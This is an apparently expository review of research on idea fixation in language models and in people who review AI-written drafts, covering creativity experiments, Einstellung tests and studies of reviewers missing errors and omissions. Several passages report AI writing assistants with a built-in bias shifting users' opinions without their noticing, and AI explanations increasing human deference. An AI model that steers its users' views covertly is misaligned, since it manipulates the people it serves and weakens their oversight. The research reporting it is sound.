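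In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, people and GPT-4o each suggested ten fitness products, one at a time, and could see their earlier ideas. The researchers labelled every idea for its area of fitness, the psychological need it met and the form of the product. For both people and GPT-4o, each extra idea added an average of 1.02 new labels out of a possible three. The researchers concluded that early ideas constrain later ones in models much as they do in people.

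Slow growth alone does not show this, because a model with a few strong habits would also produce few new labels. Comparing with separate sessions helps distinguish the explanations. The single-session figures below are estimates, calculated as three labels for the first idea plus nine times the average rate.

| Different labels in ten ideas | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First ideas from ten separate sessions | 14.3 | 8.7 |
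| All ideas from one session | About 12 | About 12 |

Ten ideas from one GPT-4o session covered more labels than ten first ideas from separate sessions. In the product-idea experiments, variety also fell sharply when GPT-4o produced each idea in a new session. Seeing its earlier ideas therefore seems to have helped the model avoid repeating itself. By contrast, ten ideas from one person were less varied than ten from different people. Fixation could explain this, but so could the fact that one person knows less than ten people.

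These results suggest that GPT-4o's lack of variety came more from training than from fixation on its own earlier ideas. Newer models may produce even less variety. In a repeat of the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, ten first ideas covered an average of only 4.2 labels. Ten identical ideas would have covered three.

Revising ideas to make them more different helped GPT-4o but not people. Both wrote ten short summaries and then changed them. New labels appeared 32% faster for GPT-4o than under the original procedure, while the rate for people hardly changed (1.02 and 1.04). GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern across the prompts. Part of the improvement may come from planning all ten ideas together, which the original procedure did not allow.

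In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested prompts meant to move models away from their usual answers. They gave five models 81 design briefs, with variations, and 25 prompts. Some prompts followed established creativity methods such as brainstorming and TRIZ, which guides inventors through conflicts between requirements. Others were short instructions to go beyond obvious answers or familiar categories.

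The short instructions raised novelty at least as much as most of the elaborate methods did. Different models still produced similar ideas, many of which relied on digital technology. Carichon and colleagues did not show the models example solutions, so their results are about reducing fixation on trained habits, not on examples. They measured novelty as an idea's distance from the ideas that two ordinary prompts produced, so a prompt could increase novelty by encouraging wild ideas, whether or not they would work.

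### Persistence with a familiar method

Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) adapted Einstellung tests for language models in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* They gave three models arithmetic problems with a missing number. Some problems had a shortcut. For example, 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ? can be solved by ignoring the sevens and adding 5 and 9, but this doesn't work for 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?. The researchers tested whether seeing problems without the shortcut first would stop the models from using it.

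Earlier examples mostly improved accuracy and did not change the number of steps in correct answers, which is not what Einstellung predicts. But the test provides very little evidence either way, because it had only six problems of each kind and three of the twelve answers that Haq and colleagues printed are wrong. For example, they give 15 as the missing number in 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, when it should be 19. A model that solved every problem would score four out of six on the shortcut problems and five out of six on the others if it were marked against these answers, and those are the highest scores they report.

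*MedEinst* (2026) looked for a similar effect in medical diagnosis, using cases in which subtle evidence contradicted the diagnosis that the rest of the case suggested. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly gave the suggested diagnosis at a rate of 61%, and larger models were not reliably better. The usual diagnosis came from training and not from an example in the prompt, so this error is closer to an expert's habit than to copying a picture.

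In longer work, a model's own first attempt could similarly make a better approach harder to find if it stays in the prompt. Researchers could test this by starting some runs with the first attempt and others without it.

### Where the comparison with people fails

Users can remove an example from a model's prompt, but not from a designer's memory. Students were still drawing the example creatures' tails more than 20 minutes after putting the examples away. A model restarted without the example or any saved record of it cannot copy it from the prompt. The choice of edit mattered in Gumaan's experiment, where deleting a mistake led the model to make it again, while describing the mistake made it less likely.

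Researchers can also test the same model repeatedly with and without an example, whereas a person who has seen the example can no longer serve as a control. If the model's probabilities are available, researchers can calculate how much the example changed the chance of a particular answer. If they can see only the finished text, they need many runs to estimate that change. Haase and colleagues found that differences between runs of the same prompt on the same model accounted for 11% of the variation in originality and 34% of the variation in the number of ideas.

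This makes it practical to repeat Jansson and Smith's experiment on a model. Researchers could give it the brief for the blind cook's measuring cup with no example, a faulty example or a sound version of the same design. They could run each prompt several hundred times, with and without a warning about the fixed steps, and count how many designs could measure continuously variable amounts. None of the studies here did this with a design problem.

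An example in a prompt may also be part of the instructions. A user who includes a finished report usually wants the same layout, and a programmer usually wants new code to match the rest of a project, so the model is right to copy those features. Copying a planted flaw is better evidence of fixation, but only if the prompt makes clear that the brief takes priority over the example. Otherwise the model may copy the flaw because the instructions conflict, even though it could have produced a sound design.

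A model and a person may copy the same flaw for different reasons, and so may need different remedies. People can copy an example from memory without noticing where the idea came from. A model usually still has the example in its prompt, and its attention circuits can directly raise the probability of the same words. A break can help a person because the example fades from memory, but waiting does not change the text in a prompt.

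## People who review drafts made by AI

In most fixation experiments, people see an example and then draw their own design. A delegator, someone who hands a task to an AI system and then judges or edits the result, starts with a finished answer instead. A student who copies the straw from a picture of a coffee cup has to draw it, but a delegator can reproduce a flaw in a draft just by leaving it unchanged. Some copying is also intended, because people who delegate want to use at least part of the draft.

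The experiments on people suggest four predictions about delegators, but each could fail for reasons specific to reviewing.

| Prediction | Human finding behind it | Why it might not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss what the draft leaves out | People who saw a measuring cup without an overflow device tended to leave it out too | Reviewers are looking for problems |
| They change details but keep the structure | Warnings about the example's features did not stop Cambridge students from drawing bicycles | Asking for a new draft costs little |
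| They underestimate the draft's influence | Engineering academics only partly noticed how an example affected their peanut shellers | Reviewers know that the draft is not their own |
| A general warning does little | Students asked to be different still gave their creatures the examples' tails | The draft stays in view, so reviewers can check it |

As in the drawing experiments, a test of whether drafts cause fixation needs a control group of people who work without a draft. Suppose 70% of reviewers approve a measuring cup that lacks an overflow device, but 60% of people who design their own cup also forget one. The draft then accounts for only 10 of those 70 percentage points. Few studies of reviewing include this comparison.

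### An image generator in a fixation experiment

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which an AI sketching assistant seemed to help people overcome design fixation. Their own experiment tested an image generator, Midjourney. They gave 60 people with some experience of visual design 20 minutes to sketch avatars for a kind, caring and intelligent chatbot. Everyone saw an example robot with 14 features, which the researchers later looked for in the sketches. A third had no further help, a third could search Google Images, and a third could use Midjourney.

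People who used Midjourney copied more of the example than the control group did, and this difference is well supported. An average sketch contained about 24% of the robot's features in the control group, 33% with image search and 35% with Midjourney, according to the researchers' statistical model. The difference between the two tools is much too small to show that AI causes more fixation than an ordinary search.

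The evidence on the other scores is weaker. People who used Midjourney drew an average of 4.6 sketches, fewer than the control group but more than the image-search group. The gap with the control group disappeared when the researchers accounted for drawing time. The estimated probability that Midjourney reduced variety was 86%. Originality probably fell too, but only by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

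Participants' prompts help explain the copying. Of the 117 prompts, 57% contained "robot", "chatbot" or "chatbox", and 44% contained a word from the brief. One person began with "kind loving caring robot". Of the 468 images Midjourney produced, 44% showed humanlike robots similar to the example. The more features these images shared with the example, the more the sketches people drew after seeing them tended to share, with a correlation of 0.56. This does not prove that the images caused the copying, because someone already thinking of robots would both ask for robots and draw them. Similarly, when delegators paste their own assumptions into a prompt, the output could repeat those assumptions, and the delegators may take this as independent support.

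Other participants moved away from the robot but fixated on the AI's images. One entered "goddess", drew a woman's face based on the results, and ended up with three similar faces. The researchers call this fixation displacement. The faces shared few features with the robot, so they received low fixation scores. A measure based on the original example can therefore miss fixation on the AI's output.

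### Better ratings for individual designs

Several later experiments found that AI improved people's designs. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, published in *Information Systems Research*, separates having an idea from turning it into a finished design. In its first experiment, 192 students designed posters to promote a rural county in China. The researchers counted the 84 design students among them as experts. Participants could use an image generator when developing ideas, when finishing the poster, at both stages or at neither. Three professional designers then rated the work from each stage.

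Using AI for ideas raised novelty ratings by 76%, and design students gained about as much as students from other subjects. Students from other subjects improved their work more if they used AI only to finish the poster. Design students who did this did not reliably improve their work and took 57% longer than design students without AI.

In a second experiment, which used a newer image generator, 120 professional designers made advertisements for a local farm product. Ratings also rose sharply when the designers used AI for ideas. Those who used it only for finishing took almost 15 minutes longer than the control group, again without a reliable gain.

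The researchers attribute the experts' extra time to fixation on their usual methods, because experts made more revisions with AI. The professionals averaged 16.3 revisions with AI and 13.0 without it. But experts may revise more because they notice more faults in AI output, which would be good judgment. The finding that the professionals did not gain is also uncertain. Using AI only for finishing improved their novelty scores by an extra 0.60 points on a seven-point scale, almost the same as the statistically significant gain of 0.62 for students from other subjects, but the estimate for the professionals was less precise.

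The participants most like delegators used AI for ideas and then finished the work without it. Among the professionals, this group's novelty scores improved by about 1.1 points less during finishing than the control group's, but their final designs still scored about 1.6 points higher. They may have been reluctant to change an impressive starting point, or there may have been less left to improve.

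At Delft University of Technology, Krajcer, Schut and colleagues (2026), in *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation*, asked 35 students of user experience design to develop three concepts without AI and then three with ChatGPT. Two experts rated the creativity of the 214 concepts without knowing which were developed with ChatGPT, and their ratings of the two sets did not differ significantly. The students were less confident in the creativity of the ideas they developed with ChatGPT, and reported less energy and engagement. Thirty students asked ChatGPT for a detailed concept, and the researchers noted eight cases of copying and pasting with minimal changes.

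The students always worked without AI first, so tiredness or a shortage of new ideas could have hidden a benefit from ChatGPT. Practice on the first three concepts could instead have made ChatGPT seem more helpful than it was. The study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it does not show that the two sets of concepts were equally creative.

Two other studies found gains, with qualifications. In *Creativity in the Age of AI* (Fu, Bin and colleagues, 2024), 36 designers made social media advertisements with and without an image generator, in varying order. Experts rated the AI-supported advertisements as more creative and weirder, but not more useful or attractive. In *The effects of generative AI model type and visual stimuli type* (Ge and Hou, 2025), design students did more creative work with a tool that makes images from text than with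 one that transforms existing images. All 84 students used AI, so the experiment does not show whether AI is better than no AI.

### Why the design experiments disagree

| Task | What the AI provided | Main measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot avatars | Images to look at while sketching | Features copied from an example | More copying |
| Posters and advertisements, ideas stage | Images to develop | Ratings of the design | Large gain |
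| Posters and advertisements, finishing stage, experts | Help with a design already under way | Improvement in ratings, and time | No reliable gain, slower work |
| User experience concepts | Text, often a complete concept | Ratings of the concept | No significant difference |
| Social media advertisements | Images for the final design | Ratings of the design | More creative, not more useful |

These results conflict less than they seem, because most of the studies did not measure fixation on a known example. A designer could stay very close to the first AI image and still receive a high novelty rating. The meta-analysis of ordinary examples similarly found a narrower range of ideas but higher novelty.

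The stage of the work also matters, because an image generator quickly gives someone with an empty page several things to try, while an expert who already has a design must make the AI's work fit it. The task may matter too, because a generated image can look more finished than a quick sketch, and De Freitas and colleagues warn that evaluators can mistake polish for quality. The Delft experts were told to judge the written descriptions and not the pictures, which would have reduced this advantage.

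The avatar experiment used a 2023 version of Midjourney and the Delft students used ChatGPT 3.5, both of which are now old. Newer models may produce better drafts, but that would not necessarily make people explore more alternatives.

### Errors and omissions that reviewers miss

A study of physicians comes closer to what delegators do. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the replies contained errors. According to the medical information service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians did not deal with these errors adequately.

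*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and of the false statements, although the first prediction implies that they should have missed omissions more often. The experiment included only four errors, so it could have missed a moderate difference. It also had no group of physicians writing their own replies, so it cannot show how many would have left out the same information without a draft.

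Researchers in other fields still expect omissions to be harder to find. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, suggests that they may be, because reviewers have to recognise what is absent. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) goes further, concluding that a lawyer can find an important case missing from a legal draft only by redoing the research. The lawyer can check a quotation against its source, but nothing in the draft points to the missing case. This conclusion is too strong if the lawyer already knows the case or has a list of issues to cover, but it is more convincing when people delegate a task because they do not know the answer themselves.

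Checking drafts with a second AI model is not yet a good solution. *One note in three* (2026) reports that AI checkers were good at detecting added or altered content in clinical notes, but close to chance at detecting omissions. A more elaborate method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. If 30 out of 100 notes omitted something, this method would flag about seven of them and two clean notes. About 25% of the 91 notes that passed would still have an omission, compared with 30% before the check, so a pass would give a doctor little reassurance.

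### What remains after editing

People often change AI drafts a good deal without removing the AI's influence. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited AI-written text to match their own style. Their edits moved the text towards that style, but it remained much closer to the AI's.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found something similar by comparing different people's texts. The AI's first drafts were much more alike than the versions people submitted. In one of the two studies, the similarity in wording had almost disappeared by submission. The AI-assisted texts were still more alike overall than texts people wrote without AI, which suggests that people changed the AI's words more than its ideas. This partly supports the prediction that reviewers keep a draft's structure, although neither study scored structure directly.

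Light editing can be a reasonable response to a good draft. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that authors made fewer edits to AI-written abstracts, mainly because of textual qualities such as readability. Authors with doctorates edited them more. Light editing is more worrying when the draft is poor. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) cites machine translation research warning that editors may make small changes to flawed text when they should rewrite it. Repairing a bad translation can also take more effort than starting again. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports the same concern about physicians' replies.

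Someone who carefully checks and approves every sentence of an AI draft could still end up with an argument they would not have chosen. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people wrote with an AI assistant that favoured a particular opinion. They accepted only the ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they considered. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, but it shows how this could happen.

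### Awareness and warnings

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, in which an assistant offered biased suggestions as participants wrote about social issues. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not notice the bias or its effect. Warning them before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

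In the Delft study, one student looked back at a concept during an interview and said, "I think I just took that idea." But 16 students reported less ownership of their ideas or less pride in them, so many knew that ChatGPT had affected their work. It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether a particular feature came from the person or the AI. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) describes this problem in projects where an AI system turns a participant's idea into a working prototype.

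*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) tested warnings on 669 people who reviewed an AI-written paragraph expressing their political opinion. Some had to acknowledge a notice before editing the paragraph and again before choosing between it and their own version. One notice said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Without a notice, participants edited the AI's paragraph 23.1% of the time and preferred it to their own 57.8% of the time. None of the notices reliably changed either figure.

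This supports the prediction about general warnings, but fixation may not be the reason. The writers may have accepted some distortion to get clearer prose. The notices also described a general tendency rather than a specific fault in the paragraph, and in the design experiments, warnings worked best when they specified the fault.

### Fixation, anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring and automation bias can keep a reviewer close to a draft, even without fixation. Anchoring is the tendency to make estimates close to a number one has already seen. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's advice despite reason to doubt it. Suppose an AI system proposes a cup with a rotating mouthpiece and estimates that it will cost 12 cents to make. Anchoring could pull the reviewer's own estimate towards 12 cents, and automation bias could lead the reviewer to accept the AI's figure even if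 there is reason to doubt it.

| Effect | What the reviewer does | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation | Fails to think of a cup without a mouthpiece | Ask for alternatives and compare them with those from people who saw no draft |
| Anchoring | Estimates 15 cents, but would have said 20 without seeing a figure | Change only the number |
| Automation bias | Suspects a leak but approves the cup because the AI recommended it | Tell some reviewers that a person wrote the same draft |

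Papers about AI writing often use "anchoring" more loosely, for any tendency to stay close to a draft. Readers can then mistake evidence about numerical estimates for evidence about ideas.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals without AI, with an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and written reasons for it. According to De Freitas and colleagues' summary, the reasons made evaluators follow the AI more often, especially when it recommended rejection, but did not help them recognise its mistakes. Evaluators who saw reasons also paid less attention to the proposals. Only recommendations without reasons improved decisions compared with no AI.

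This result is evidence of automation bias, not fixation, because the evaluators were not revising a draft or looking for a better design. More accurate AI may increase this kind of deference. In the formal model in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less reason to stay attentive as AI gets better, so a person may do worse with a better system than with a weaker one.

### Practices for delegators

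Researchers have tested some of the practices in the table, but seldom with people approving a complete draft. The others are inferences from research on fixation.

| Practice | Status | Evidence or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Write the draft yourself and ask AI to comment on particular passages | Tested | Less pasted text, similar quality |
| List your own ideas before consulting AI | Tested for ideas, not for reviewing | People kept more original ideas in two studies |
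| Hide the AI's reasons when screening proposals | Tested | Better decisions than without AI, while showing reasons removed the benefit |
| Display a general warning about AI | Tested | No reliable effect on editing |
| Ask a second model to find omissions | Tested on clinical notes | Catches only some of them |
| Write acceptance criteria before opening the draft | Inferred | Gives reviewers a way to notice missing parts |
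| Look for a named fault | Inferred | Specific warnings worked better in design experiments |
| Compare several drafts | Inferred | Another draft may contain what the first one lacks |
| Take a break before approving the draft | Inferred | Breaks help with puzzles, but the draft is still there afterwards |

*AnchoredAI* (2025) compared a tool that attaches AI comments to particular passages of a writer's own text with an ordinary chat window. With the attached comments, people pasted fewer words, changed less of the document and felt more ownership of it than with the chat window. The quality of their revisions was similar. Attached comments suit people who want help with their own writing, but they save less work than delegating the whole draft.

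Writing acceptance criteria before reading a draft could help most with omissions. For the blind cook's measuring cup, a delegator might require that it measure any amount, let the cook check the level without looking, and deal with any excess liquid. A draft with no overflow device would then fail the third requirement. If the delegator wrote the list after reading the draft, the draft might influence it. But the list can't help with a requirement the delegator has never thought of. Researchers could test the practice by having some reviewers write criteria before reading a draft and others afterwards, then counting how many in each group notice a planted omission.

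For many tasks, making a full attempt before reading the AI's draft would defeat the purpose of delegating. A short outline of the main decisions would take less effort and might preserve some independence, but people can also become fixated on their own first idea. The Delft students had already developed three concepts when they turned to ChatGPT, and some still copied its answers.

There is no direct evidence here that people review several drafts better than one. Professional designers who used AI for ideas tried about twice as many ideas as those who did not (3.7 against 1.9), but most took only one into the finishing stage.

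The benefit of several drafts also depends on how much they differ. Suppose each draft of the measuring cup has a 60% chance of lacking an overflow device. If the drafts are independent, the chance that all three lack one is about 22%:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22

If the drafts come from one model with the same prompt, they may omit the same thing, and the chance of this could be close to 60%. Comparing the drafts should be more useful if the reviewer asks for different approaches or uses different models.
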